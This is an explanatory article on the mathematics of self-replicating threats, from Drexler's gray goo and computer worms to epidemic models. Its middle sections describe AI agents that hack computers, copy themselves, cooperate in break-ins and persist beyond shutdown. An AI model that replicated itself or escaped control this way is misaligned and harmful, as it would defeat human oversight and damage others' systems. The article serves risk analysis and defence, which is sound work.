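# Exponential spread and the claim that a fast self-replicating threat would reach every host before people can react

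## The claim and the ideas behind it

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which can make copies in turn. Bacteria and computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, are replicators. An AI system that could install itself on other people's computers and keep copying itself from there would be one too. Because each new copy also makes copies, a replicator's numbers grow exponentially, and a population too small to notice may become enormous in a couple of dozen rounds of copying. For this reason, writers on nanotechnology, computer security and AI have warned since the 1980s that a harmful replicator that copied itself fast enough would be everywhere before people could react.

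### The argument and its premises

Few of these writers set out every step. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each copy makes more than one further copy.
2. The replicator can reach and infect every host, a host being a machine, organism or other site that the replicator needs in order to run and copy itself.
3. Saturation, the point at which no uninfected host remains, comes sooner than people can notice the spread, decide what to do and act.
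4. Nothing else stops the spread.

Therefore the replicator infects every host.

Premise 1 accounts for the growth through the reproduction number, which is the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before something removes it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models populations of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and counts a new member only when it is running and can help to add more. Moving a model's files to another machine is not enough by itself.

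Premise 2 is stronger than it looks. A worm that exploits a flaw in one make of web server can infect only machines that run that software, however often it attacks others. A replicator's susceptible hosts are those it can reach and infect by the means it has. If premise 2 covers only susceptible hosts, the conclusion is only that the replicator infects all of those, which may be nearly all hosts or a small minority.

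Premise 3 compares the time to saturation with the response time, which runs from the start of spread until countermeasures reduce it. Premise 4 covers everything else that might hinder the spread, such as a shortage of raw material, a congested network or a fault in the replicator.

People who draw the first conclusion often draw a second, that the outcome will be total or negligible and seldom in between. A replicator dies out early and does little harm if its copies fail to replace themselves, but reaches every host if all four premises hold. A middling outcome requires something to halt the growth partway, and fast growth leaves little time for that. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguishes endurable disasters, from which the victims can recover, from terminal ones. He calls it "unworkable" to deal with global terminal disasters by waiting to see what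 happens and learning from it. Self-replicating robots the size of bacteria are the first extinction risk on his list. His distinction sorts disasters by severity and gives no reason to think that a replicator's outcomes cluster at the two extremes. Support for that has to come from the mathematics of growth.

### Growth without a limit and in a finite pool

Two measures of speed matter here. The generation time is the average time from one copy's start to the start of the copies it makes. The doubling time is the time in which the number of active copies doubles. With a constant doubling time T and N₀ copies at the start, the number of copies after time t is

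N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Ten doublings multiply the population by about a thousand, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. The number of hosts therefore has little effect on how long it takes to reach them all. Reaching a thousand times as many hosts takes only about ten more doublings. Likewise, when one host in a thousand carries a copy, about ten more doublings would cover them all if the population kept doubling. Anyone who judges the danger by the number of hosts infected so far will underestimate it until very late.

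Generation time and doubling time are equal when every copy makes exactly one more per generation, all at once, and none drop out. Otherwise they can differ. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas considered a machine that puts each finished part of its offspring to work immediately. He wrote that the population then grows as e^(t/τ), where τ is the replication time, so it doubles in about 0.69 of that time. He also noted that if only the replicators at the edge of an expanding patch can find material, growth is polynomial, like the area of a spreading stain, and falls far behind any exponential.

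No real pool is endless, and the standard correction is the logistic curve. Let K be the number of susceptible hosts and r the initial growth rate, equal to 0.693/T. Then

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K), with the solution N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt)).

The factor in brackets is the share of the pool still uninfected. Each copy keeps trying hosts at the same rate, but more and more of its attempts reach hosts that are already infected. When half the pool is infected, half the attempts that reach the pool cause no new infection. Paxson (2017), in *Malware*, a computer security lecture at Berkeley, fits this curve to Code Red, a 2001 worm, and likewise explains that the curve bends because new victims become harder to find.

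One copy in a pool of a million susceptible hosts gives these figures:

| Initial doubling times elapsed | Copies, unlimited growth | Copies, pool of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 15 | 32,800 | 31,700 |
| 18 | 262,000 | 208,000 |
| 20 | 1,050,000 | 512,000 |
| 22 | 4,190,000 | 807,000 |
| 25 | 33,600,000 | 971,000 |

The two columns are almost the same for the first fifteen doubling times, so no one can tell from early data on an outbreak where it will level off. The finite pool later delays saturation but does not prevent it. Spread from a tenth of the pool to nine-tenths takes about 6.3 doubling times, whatever the pool's size, and this is the best support for the second conclusion. A countermeasure that stops the spread completely will leave a middling outcome only if it takes effect inside that window. The window lasts under two hours for a replicator that doubles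 every 1,000 seconds. It lasts six weeks for one that doubles every week, so a middling outcome no longer requires unlikely timing.

The logistic curve cannot prove the argument, though, because it assumes two of the premises. It has no term for hosts that people repair, disconnect or protect during the outbreak, so the equation always ends with the whole pool infected. That pool, K, includes only susceptible hosts. In Paxson's example, each infected machine tries 250 internet addresses per unit of time, and 2% of addresses run the vulnerable software, so it makes five useful contacts. Such a worm can infect its whole pool and still leave 98% of addresses uninfected. A denser pool of susceptible hosts gives a scanning worm more hosts to infect and also makes it spread faster, so speed and reach are not independent.

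### Drexler's replicator

The best-known worked example comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage. Drexler estimated that a machine able to build a copy of itself would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as fast as a bacterium reproduces in good conditions.

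If one machine did all the building, at 1,000 seconds per copy, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy builds too, the number of machines doubles 36 times in those ten hours and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion. Drexler added, correctly, that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. If their atoms weigh as much as carbon on average, the 69 billion machines weigh little more than a milligram at ten hours, and the total reaches a ton about eight hours later.

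The arithmetic is correct, but Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals with its materials and energy supplied, and the calculation assumes they never run out. Elsewhere in the book, he imagined artificial "bacteria" outside the bottle that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He warned that such machines could be "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop", at least if people made no preparation. This became known as the gray goo problem. Retellings tend to leave out the condition about preparation, which matters because it means that human choices can affect whether premise 3 holds.

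### Freitas's limits

Freitas first calculated how fast a worse version of the scenario could unfold. A stripped-down replicator of 70 million atoms might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing obstructed growth, one such machine would turn the carbon of all living things into replicators in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. He then examined what would slow this growth.

Distance would be a weak barrier. Replicators drifting on the wind at about 10 metres a second would need most of a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut that to 40 minutes. Shortages of materials would limit them more. The designs of the time called for much more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, and waiting for it could make replication take up to 41 times as long, although a better choice of ingredients would relieve some of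 the shortages. Energy could also limit the replicators. Diamond-like machinery stores more energy than the plants it would feed on, so they might be unable to convert all of the biosphere's carbon using chemical energy alone.

Waste heat is the tightest of Freitas's limits. He used a figure from Drexler's later work of about 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of replicator built. The Earth's surface can shed heat into space only so fast at a given temperature, which caps the combined activity of all replicators. Once the replicators reach that cap, every doubling of their population halves each machine's pace, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last doubling then takes about as long as all the earlier doublings under the cap combined.

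Suppose the replicators hold the surface at 300 kelvin (about 27°C), some 19 degrees above the baseline in Freitas's calculation. They reach the cap when they make up 0.001% of the world's biomass. By his formula, replicators with a 100-second replication time could complete the roughly 95 doublings to that point in less than two hours. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. If the replicators kept the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas judged to be near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to finish.

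Replicators that ran hotter would consume the biomass sooner, but they would also be detectable sooner. Very slow replicators would have to remove biomass faster than plants grow back, which Freitas estimated would take between 0.4% and 10% of the global total a year. He examined several variants of the scenario and found early detection feasible in each. In one, the replicators feed on carbon at the sea floor, and existing instruments could detect their heat before they had used a billionth of that carbon.

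These limits weaken premise 3 much more than premise 4. Heat slows the replicators and makes them easier to notice, but nothing in the calculation stops them. By the same figures, replicators not designed to avoid detection could let the surface warm to the boiling point of water and finish in little over three weeks. Freitas's reassurance therefore depends on people watching for the signs and having defences ready, and he listed human readiness as the most important limit.

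The heat figure is also disputed. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of the value Freitas used, might be possible in theory. At that efficiency, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas replied that no known design came close to that efficiency. Peter McCluskey objected that replicators can kill living things without converting them, so the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable the biomass. On that basis, destruction could spread about ten times faster than Freitas's analysis suggests. McCluskey also doubted that detection is the hard part, and named AIDS and wildfires as comparable problems. This is a fair point, because people can see a wildfire and still fail to put it out, and premise 3 is about acting as well as noticing.

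Drexler later moved away from the scenario because he thought nobody had an incentive to build a runaway replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called it "an obsolete distraction", arguing that factories that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to make things with atomic precision, so nobody has a reason to do the hard engineering a runaway replicator would take. He still held that physical law does not forbid one. His later position does not dispute the growth rates or the four premises, only that anyone will build the thing they describe, so it offers little reassurance about someone who wants to do harm. Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse above accident for much the same reason. Careful engineers can make a replicator depend on a rare chemical absent from nature, which leaves it almost no susceptible hosts, but a malicious builder will leave that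 safeguard out.

### The claim about worms and the claim about AI

Computer worms are a real example of self-replicators with generation times of seconds. In 2001, Science News reported a prediction by Nicholas Weaver, a graduate student at Berkeley, that an efficient worm could attack all vulnerable machines worldwide in about 15 minutes, "before people could respond". His claim concerns vulnerable machines, or susceptible hosts. The boundary between machines that a worm of that period could and could not infect was fairly sharp, because the worm carried a fixed set of attacks that failed once a machine's owner had repaired the flaws they exploited.

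AI may let worms infect more kinds of machines. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, whose team built a prototype AI worm in June 2026, explains that such a worm can study each device and choose an attack to suit it. Because those attacks can exploit reused passwords and badly configured databases, among other weaknesses, defenders can no longer stop the worm by fixing a set list of flaws. It can also attack machines that no human attacker would spend time on, such as an old laptop in a basement. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) reports the AI company's warning that worms able to take over smart home networks may be only months away.

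Other writers discuss AI systems that copy themselves on their own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent leaves the machines it started on and begins to replicate, there is "no single off switch", only a growing population scattered over many places. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a system that spreads across the world's computing infrastructure, hides, and passes a "point of no return" after which people cannot restore control. Crawley and Tanaka cite a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets (networks of hijacked machines under common control). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, though it adds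 that some recent agents have acted autonomously and maliciously.

The claim needs different premises for a worm than for an AI. A worm with fixed attacks needs a widespread flaw and enough speed to exploit it before owners patch it. An AI replicator needs the skill to keep finding new ways in and hosts with enough computing power to run it. A cheap camera may be easy to break into but unable to run a large model, so an AI can't necessarily run on every machine it can attack. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts that this constraint will loosen as self-replication becomes possible on cheaper hardware.

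The conclusions also differ, because Weaver predicted saturation, whereas the warnings about self-copying AI are mostly about permanence. A population of agents could be impossible to remove even while it occupied a tiny share of the world's computers. The agents could persist without outrunning the human response in the first hour, as long as they kept replacing their losses indefinitely while people tried to shut them down. Crawley and Tanaka state this condition explicitly: the population grows only while additions outpace losses. The exponential growth in their simplest model also assumes that computing power, stolen credentials and recruitable systems never run short, an assumption hidden in Drexler's example of the bottle of chemicals too.

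Axios describes another route to disaster, in which AI helps build more powerful versions of itself before humans can understand them. Writers often compare this process to a chain reaction. The AI's ability multiplies, while the number of copies may hardly change, so the logistic curve for a pool of hosts can't be used to estimate how far such growth would go.

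## When copying spreads and when it dies out

Premise 1 holds when the reproduction number, R, is above one. On average, one copy leads to R copies in the next generation, R² in the generation after that, and Rⁿ after n generations. With R at 1.5, ten generations turn one copy into about 58 on average. With R at 0.9, they turn a hundred copies into about 35. When R is below one, the average number of copies that ever exist, including the first, is

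1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

This comes to 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is exactly 1, the average number of copies in each generation stays the same, but chance variation eventually ends the line unless every copy makes exactly one more.

R starts at R0, when every host in the pool is uninfected, and falls as more hosts become infected. R also depends on how long a copy lasts, which the logistic curve leaves out. Programs crash and owners clean their machines, so premise 1 can fail even for a replicator that copies itself very quickly.

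### Reproduction number and speed

Suppose a copy makes further copies at a steady rate b and faces a steady risk d of removal. It lasts for a time 1/d on average, so

R0 = b/d and r = b − d,

where r is the initial growth rate. R0 passes one exactly when r passes zero, so the two numbers always agree on whether the replicator spreads, but one can be large while the other is small. A program that copies itself once a minute but lasts only 54 seconds on average has an R0 of 0.9, and its numbers halve about every six minutes. A program that copies itself once a year and lasts ten years has an R0 of 10, although its numbers take nine months to double.

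Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed. One of their examples is HIV in South Africa in the 1990s, which grew at about 0.45 a year, doubling roughly every 18 months. They assume that 23% of transmission happens early, about three months after infection on average, and the rest after an average of ten years. On those figures R is about 3.6, so each infected person passed HIV on to several others on average, even though it spread slowly.

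Speed is a much greater problem for defenders who clean up after an outbreak than for those who already have a barrier in place. A barrier that blocks a fixed share of copying attempts stops the spread if it cuts them by a factor of at least R. When R is 2, blocking half is enough, whether the replicator doubles every second or every year. Defenders who rely on finding and removing copies have to remove them at a rate higher than r. If the replicator doubles every 1,000 seconds, they have to remove copies within about 24 minutes on average.

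Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, apply this to worms that try internet addresses at random. If a machine can try at most M addresses before someone checks it, and a share p of all addresses is vulnerable, then R is M × p. The worm is certain to die out if M is no more than 1/p. For the Code Red worm, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, the limit is 11,930 attempts per machine. For Slammer, with about 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is 35,791.

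The condition does not depend on how fast the worm makes attempts. Under a cap of 10,000 attempts, Code Red would reach the limit in ten seconds if it tried a thousand addresses a second and in nearly three hours if it tried one a second, but R would be about 0.84 either way. Sellke and colleagues calculated a 99% chance that the worm would then infect fewer than 360 machines, about 0.1% of those vulnerable. They proposed counting attempts over weeks, which would leave room for ordinary use. However, machines or networks across the internet would have to enforce the cap, and the numbers hold only for a worm that guesses addresses at random. A worm that carried a list of vulnerable addresses would waste few attempts and could have a large R under the same cap.

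### The chance of early extinction

An R0 above one does not guarantee a major outbreak, meaning one that survives the early stage, when chance can end it, and infects a sizeable share of the susceptible hosts. For example, the first copy may crash before it makes another. Mathematicians calculate the odds of a major outbreak with a branching process, a model in which every copy independently makes a random number of further copies, with the same probabilities for each. Francis Galton posed the problem in 1873 to find out how often family names die out, and Leo Szilard reinvented the method in the 1930s for neutrons in a chain reaction.

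Let p₀ be the probability that a copy makes no further copies, p₁ the probability that it makes one, and so on. Let q be the chance that the whole line descended from one copy eventually dies out. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, derive q by considering what the first copy does. With probability p₀ it makes none, and the line has ended. With probability p₁ it makes one, whose own line must then die out, which has chance q. With probability p₂ it makes two, and both lines must die out, which has chance q². Adding up the cases gives

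q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + … = G(q).

The value q = 1 always solves this equation, because the probabilities add up to one, but it may not be the chance of extinction. Let qₙ be the chance that the line has ended by generation n. Then q₀ = 0, since the first copy exists, and the same reasoning as before gives qₙ₊₁ = G(qₙ). These values never decrease. Because G is an increasing function, a value no higher than a solution leads to another value no higher than that solution, so the values never pass any solution. They therefore settle at the smallest solution, which is the chance of extinction.

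The slope of G at q = 1 is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, which is R, the average number of copies each copy makes. G also curves upwards. If R is above one, the graph of G must meet the line y = q somewhere below 1, and the replicator has some chance of surviving. If R is one or less, the graph and the line meet only at 1 and extinction is certain, except when every copy makes exactly one more.

The average alone does not fix q. Three replicators can all have R = 2 and very different prospects:

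- **Poisson copying.** Each copy makes a great many attempts, each with a small chance of success, as a scanning worm does. Then G(q) = e^(2(q − 1)), and the smallest solution is about 0.20.
- **Geometric copying.** Each copy makes others at a steady rate and faces a steady risk of removal, so some copies last much longer than others. Then G(q) = 1/(3 − 2q), which leads to 2q² − 3q + 1 = 0, with solutions 0.5 and 1. For any R above one, the chance of extinction under this pattern is 1/R.
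- **Very uneven copying.** Most copies make none and a few make a great many. The usual description is a negative binomial distribution, which has a dispersion parameter k. The smaller k is, the more uneven the copying. With k = 0.1, G(q) = (1 + 20(1 − q))^(−0.1), and the smallest solution is about 0.89.

The negative binomial includes the other two patterns, since k = 1 gives geometric copying and a very large k approaches Poisson copying.

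| Copying pattern, R = 2 | Copies that make no others | Chance that one start dies out | Chance that ten starts all die out | Starts needed for a 99% chance that one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 0.20 | about 1 in 8 million | 3 |
| Geometric | 33% | 0.50 | about 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 74% | 0.89 | 0.31 | 40 |

Lines that die out usually do so quickly. In the Poisson case, the chance that the line has ended is 0.135 after one generation, 0.177 after two and 0.193 after three, which is 95% of the final figure. These lines are also very small. Counting the first copy, they average about 1.7 copies with Poisson copying, 2 with geometric copying and 2.3 with k = 0.1.

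When R is 2, an outbreak either dies out after a handful of copies or grows large, which partly supports the claim that outcomes are either total or negligible. How large it grows depends on the pool of hosts and on what people do. The gap between the two outcomes narrows as R approaches 1. If R is 1.1 and the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, outbreaks that die out average about 11 copies, and some reach many more. A replicator that barely replaces its losses can therefore cause a moderate-sized outbreak that ends without anyone intervening.

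### Uneven copying

The 0.89 in the table is relevant to real outbreaks. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at about 0.1 for the early pandemic, with roughly 10% of infected people causing 80% of further infections. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, had already argued that R0 hides this kind of variation, which was conspicuous in the 2003 SARS outbreak because certain patients infected unusually many others. They estimated a k of 0.16 for SARS from data on individual transmission. They also found that uneven transmission makes extinction more likely, but that surviving outbreaks grow more explosively.

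The faster growth follows from the averages. With R at 2, the average number of copies after n generations is 2ⁿ, however unevenly the replicator copies itself. If 89% of starts die out, the surviving 11% must average about nine times 2ⁿ copies, which puts them a little over three doublings ahead. With Poisson copying, survivors are only about a third of a doubling ahead. Survivors gain this lead in the first few generations, then grow by a factor of two per generation. Uneven copying therefore makes an outbreak less likely but leaves people less time to react if one occurs.

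An AI replicator would plausibly copy itself unevenly too, since a copy on a powerful server with access to many other machines could do far more than a copy on an isolated laptop. But nobody can look up its k in advance, and the forecast depends heavily on such details. Boudreau and colleagues tested how much small errors in the copying probabilities change the predicted chance of extinction. When copying is fairly even, the prediction is most sensitive to these errors when R0 is close to one. When k is 0.3 or less, it is most sensitive at higher values of R0, where one might expect the outcome to be clearer. Their version of the branching process also assumes that the population of hosts never runs out and never reacts, and that the replicator never changes.

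### Several starts

If each copy's line has a probability q of dying out, the chance that n independent lines all die out is qⁿ. Even very uneven copying therefore offers little protection against someone who can release a replicator forty times. Universities in the United Kingdom came close to a natural test of this in autumn 2020, when students arrived with different numbers of COVID-19 infections. *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students* fits the formula to the share of universities that had an outbreak of at least 200 cases. The best fit was a 0.958 chance that any single introduction would die out. At that rate, 16 arriving infections have about an even chance of causing an outbreak, and 50 have a chance of almost nine in ten. This supports the model only tentatively, because universities with more arriving cases may have differed in other ways.

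The formula is correct only if copies fail independently, and that assumption is weak for software. If forty copies of a worm all rely on the same flaw, a single configuration error in the worm or one early patch can stop them all. The true chance of extinction is then higher than qⁿ.

The same formula shows how many infected hosts an outbreak needs before it is unlikely to die out by chance. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, use the geometric case, in which an outbreak with I infected hosts dies out by chance with probability (1/R0)^I. Extinction becomes unlikely once the number of infected hosts is well above 1/ln(R0), and its probability falls below 1% at about 5/ln(R0). For real diseases, they put the threshold at around 5 to 20 infected hosts unless R0 is close to one, and it is higher when transmission is uneven.

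In two of their examples, these numbers are small compared with the number of cases people tend to notice. The smallpox that escaped from a Birmingham laboratory in 1966 had an R0 of about 1.6. Nine infections were enough to reduce the chance of natural fade-out to 0.1%, but doctors did not recognise the disease until around the 45th case. For SARS in Singapore, it took 27 infections because transmission was so uneven. The authorities had detected 57 cases by the time they brought in strict controls, although some of those patients may no longer have been infectious. So by the time people notice an outbreak, they can seldom count on it dying out by chance.

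### When R depends on the number of copies

Below Hartfield and Alizon's threshold, the replicator can die out by chance, but it still grows on average because each copy makes more than one other, regardless of how many there are. In some populations the members help each other, so R itself rises with their number. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived a toxic silver solution longer than a goldfish on its own. The effect is strong if R exceeds one only above a critical population size, so that a population below that size shrinks.

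Some parasites have such a threshold because they must find a mate inside the same host. *Is There a Worm on That Branch (2019)* discusses the worms that cause lymphatic filariasis, whose transmission in theory cannot continue once prevalence falls below a breakpoint. That breakpoint could be far less than one infected person in 1,000 or even 10,000, which health workers can hardly measure. Decline becomes the expected result below the breakpoint, but chance can also eliminate the infection well above it.

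Crawley and Tanaka argue that AI agents could have a strong Allee effect if they cooperate in breaking into computers, as agents did in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In their model, agents repeatedly attempt to gain resources to run more agents. A successful attempt adds κ agents for each existing one, and a share μ of the agents is lost during each attempt. If agents work alone and each succeeds with probability s, the growth per agent during one attempt is κs − μ. This rate doesn't depend on the number of agents, so when κs is less than μ, a large group shrinks proportionally as fast as a small one.

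If all N agents work on a joint attempt, the growth per agent becomes

κ × p(N) − μ,

where p(N) is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds. To find p(N), they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. A larger group can explore more branches, but each further level of the tree costs several times as much work as the last. The result is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β),

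where p_ref is the success rate in a tested group of N_ref agents. The number β measures how much the group gains from cooperation, and every doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20%, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group then reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but the reductions accumulate. The critical number is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would therefore see the population shrink, even though 500 of the same agents would grow in number on average.

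The threshold is the point where R equals 1. An agent lasts for 1/μ attempts on average and accounts for κ × p(N) new agents in each, so R is κ × p(N)/μ. In the example, R is 0.5 at 16 agents and 1 at 463. It then rises slowly, to about 1.1 at twice the critical number and 1.4 at 10,000 agents, and reaches 2 only at about 1.7 million. Because cooperation adds so little, a population that had just crossed the threshold would need many rounds of attempts to double. Crossing it would satisfy premise 1, but growth would still be too slow for premise 3.

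The result depends on several assumptions, which Crawley and Tanaka state openly:

- **Losses are constant.** The share of agents lost per attempt does not change with the size of the population. If larger groups are easier to detect, the critical number rises, and growth may stop again at some higher number.
- **Nothing becomes scarce.** The cooperative model keeps this assumption from the simplest one.
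- **Additions are proportional to N.** One success lets every agent add more, as if the group had opened a door that all of them could use. If a success instead yielded a server with room for fifty agents, it would matter a great deal to a group of 16 and hardly at all to a group of 10,000.

Averages can also mislead when copies make a joint attempt. Independent copies have good and bad luck at different times, which evens out in a large population, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. Suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, which fits the example's required success rate of 20%. A success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure by 0.9. At the critical number, one attempt in five succeeds, so five typical attempts multiply the population by 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.92. A typical population therefore shrinks even though the average holds steady. With these values, typical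 growth would begin only at around 1,900 agents. The discrepancy is much smaller if each attempt changes the population only slightly. A short run of successes could also carry a group from below the threshold to above it.

The threshold also depends on how agents cooperate. In one of the paper's variants, agents duplicate some of each other's work, and the threshold rises to 1,714. If a shared communication channel limits the useful work of a large group, the threshold may be close to the original, at about 550, or may not exist if the gain from cooperation is too small. In another variant, crowding makes very large groups less effective than medium-sized ones, and the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Above the upper limit it shrinks, so it would tend to hover near that limit. The spread would then be somewhere between negligible and total even without human intervention,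 although agents could escape the limit by splitting into separate groups.

There is little evidence for the value of β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and obtained values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical number falls from about 1,800 at the lowest value to about 90 at the highest. Each fit used three data points, and the test did not ask agents to set up further agents. They state that the model does not establish whether current populations are near a threshold.

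Tests on small groups of agents may not predict how large groups behave. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka recommend enlarging groups gradually in controlled environments and measuring how the success rate changes with size. They also recommend repeating the measurements for every new generation of models, because more capable agents need fewer partners to reach the same success rate.

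A critical number would also help defenders. An ordinary replicator with R above one can recover from a few surviving copies, so defenders have to find nearly all of them or keep R below one until the rest die out. Agents that depended on cooperation would decline once enough of them were gone, or once defenders cut the communication between them. The survivors could rebuild only by improving their individual skill, finding weaker targets or recruiting enough partners to reach the critical number again.

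## How much of a population an unchecked outbreak reaches

An outbreak that survives its early stage keeps growing until uninfected hosts become scarce. If nobody reacts, the share of susceptible hosts it eventually infects, called its final size, depends largely on how long infected hosts stay infectious.

### The SI and SIR models

Epidemiologists call the model behind the logistic curve the SI model, after its two states, susceptible and infected. In this model, every host is equally likely to come into contact with every other. Infected hosts never stop attempting to infect others, so the replicator eventually infects every host it can reach.

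The SIR model adds a third state, "removed". After a while, an infected host stops being infectious and can't catch the infection again. It may have died or become immune, or, if it is a computer, its owner may have cleaned it and fixed the flaw. Let s be the share of hosts that have never caught the infection and i the share that are infectious now. With copying rate b and removal rate d, so that R0 = b/d,

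ds/dt = −b × s × i

di/dt = b × s × i − d × i = (R0 × s − 1) × d × i.

The number of infectious hosts grows while R0 × s is above one, where s is the fraction of hosts still susceptible, and shrinks afterwards. If R0 is 2, growth stops once half the hosts have caught the infection. Infectious hosts continue to infect others after that, but each infects fewer than one on average, so the outbreak dies out before it reaches every host.

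Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, showed that an epidemic can end long before it runs out of susceptible people, even if the germ never weakens. They assumed that everyone is equally susceptible at first and that one infection gives complete immunity.

The assumption of immunity often fails for software. Restarting a computer may clear a worm from its memory but leave the flaw in place, so the worm can return. In the SIS model, hosts become susceptible again after each infection. If R0 is above one, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, which is half the hosts when R0 is 2. But the infection keeps circulating, so it eventually reaches every host at least once. Some hosts therefore escape infection permanently only if removal gives lasting protection or the replicator dies out.

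### The final-size equation

The SIR model leads to a simple equation for the final size, z. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, derives it by working out a host's chance of escaping infection. In a large pool of N hosts, the steps are:

1. By the end of the outbreak, zN hosts have caught the infection.
2. Each of them makes R0 contacts on average that would infect an uninfected host. These contacts fall at random across the pool, so the chance that a given infected host makes one with a given other host is about R0/N.
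3. A host stays uninfected only if it escapes all zN infected hosts. The chance of this is about (1 − R0/N)^(zN), which is very close to e^(−R0 × z) when N is large.
4. The share of hosts that escape is also 1 − z, by definition.

Therefore 1 − z = e^(−R0 × z), or

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z).

Since z appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved by repeated substitution. With R0 = 2 and a starting value of z = 1, the successive results are 0.865, 0.823, 0.807 and 0.801, and they converge to about 0.797.

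| R0 | Share infected by the time growth stops | Final size | Share never infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 0.7% |

The final size of an outbreak is well above the share infected when growth stops, because many hosts are still infectious at that point and go on to infect others. Protecting hosts beforehand avoids this overshoot. In Britton's example, with R0 at 1.5, an outbreak infects 58% of an unprotected population, but immunising a third of the population beforehand prevents a major outbreak.

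An outbreak with an R0 of 5 infects nearly every host, but infecting all of them takes a higher R0. When R0 is large, the expected number of hosts that escape is roughly N × e^(−R0), where N is the total number of hosts. With a million hosts, R0 would have to be about 14 for that number to fall to one. The difference matters little for a computer network, which is in serious trouble at 99% infection, but much more if the hosts are people and the question is whether anyone survives.

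Kermack and McKendrick also found that a denser population ends up with fewer uninfected members, in absolute numbers, than a sparser one. For example, a worm that tries random addresses might have an R0 of 1 when 100,000 machines are vulnerable. If 200,000 are vulnerable, R0 is 2 and about 41,000 machines escape infection, but if 300,000 are vulnerable, R0 is 3 and only about 18,000 escape.

The final-size equation contains R0 but not the growth rate. A replicator that doubles every minute and one that doubles every year infect the same share of their host populations if they have the same R0 and nobody reacts. *Epidemic prediction and control in clustered populations* (2010) notes that the equation holds for any distribution of recovery times, provided the population is homogeneous. Faster growth can increase the final size only by leaving people less time to lower R.

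### Two peaks

The value z = 0 solves the equation for every R0 and corresponds to an outbreak that dies out early. Britton describes a threshold theorem for very large pools with R0 above one, under which the share of hosts infected is almost certain to be close to zero if the outbreak dies out early, and close to the positive solution otherwise.

Britton simulated 10,000 outbreaks in a population of 1,000, each starting from one infected individual, with an R0 of 1.5 and a constant risk of removal. In theory, two-thirds of them should die out early, and the rest should become major outbreaks that infect about 583 individuals each. In the simulation, 67.8% died out early, and nearly all the others ended within 100 of 583. The share of the population that major outbreaks infect varies less in larger populations. In a population of a million, nearly all major outbreaks would infect between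 57.5% and 58.5%.

Almost no outbreaks end at an intermediate size, because an outbreak with many active copies is very unlikely to die out by chance before it runs short of hosts.

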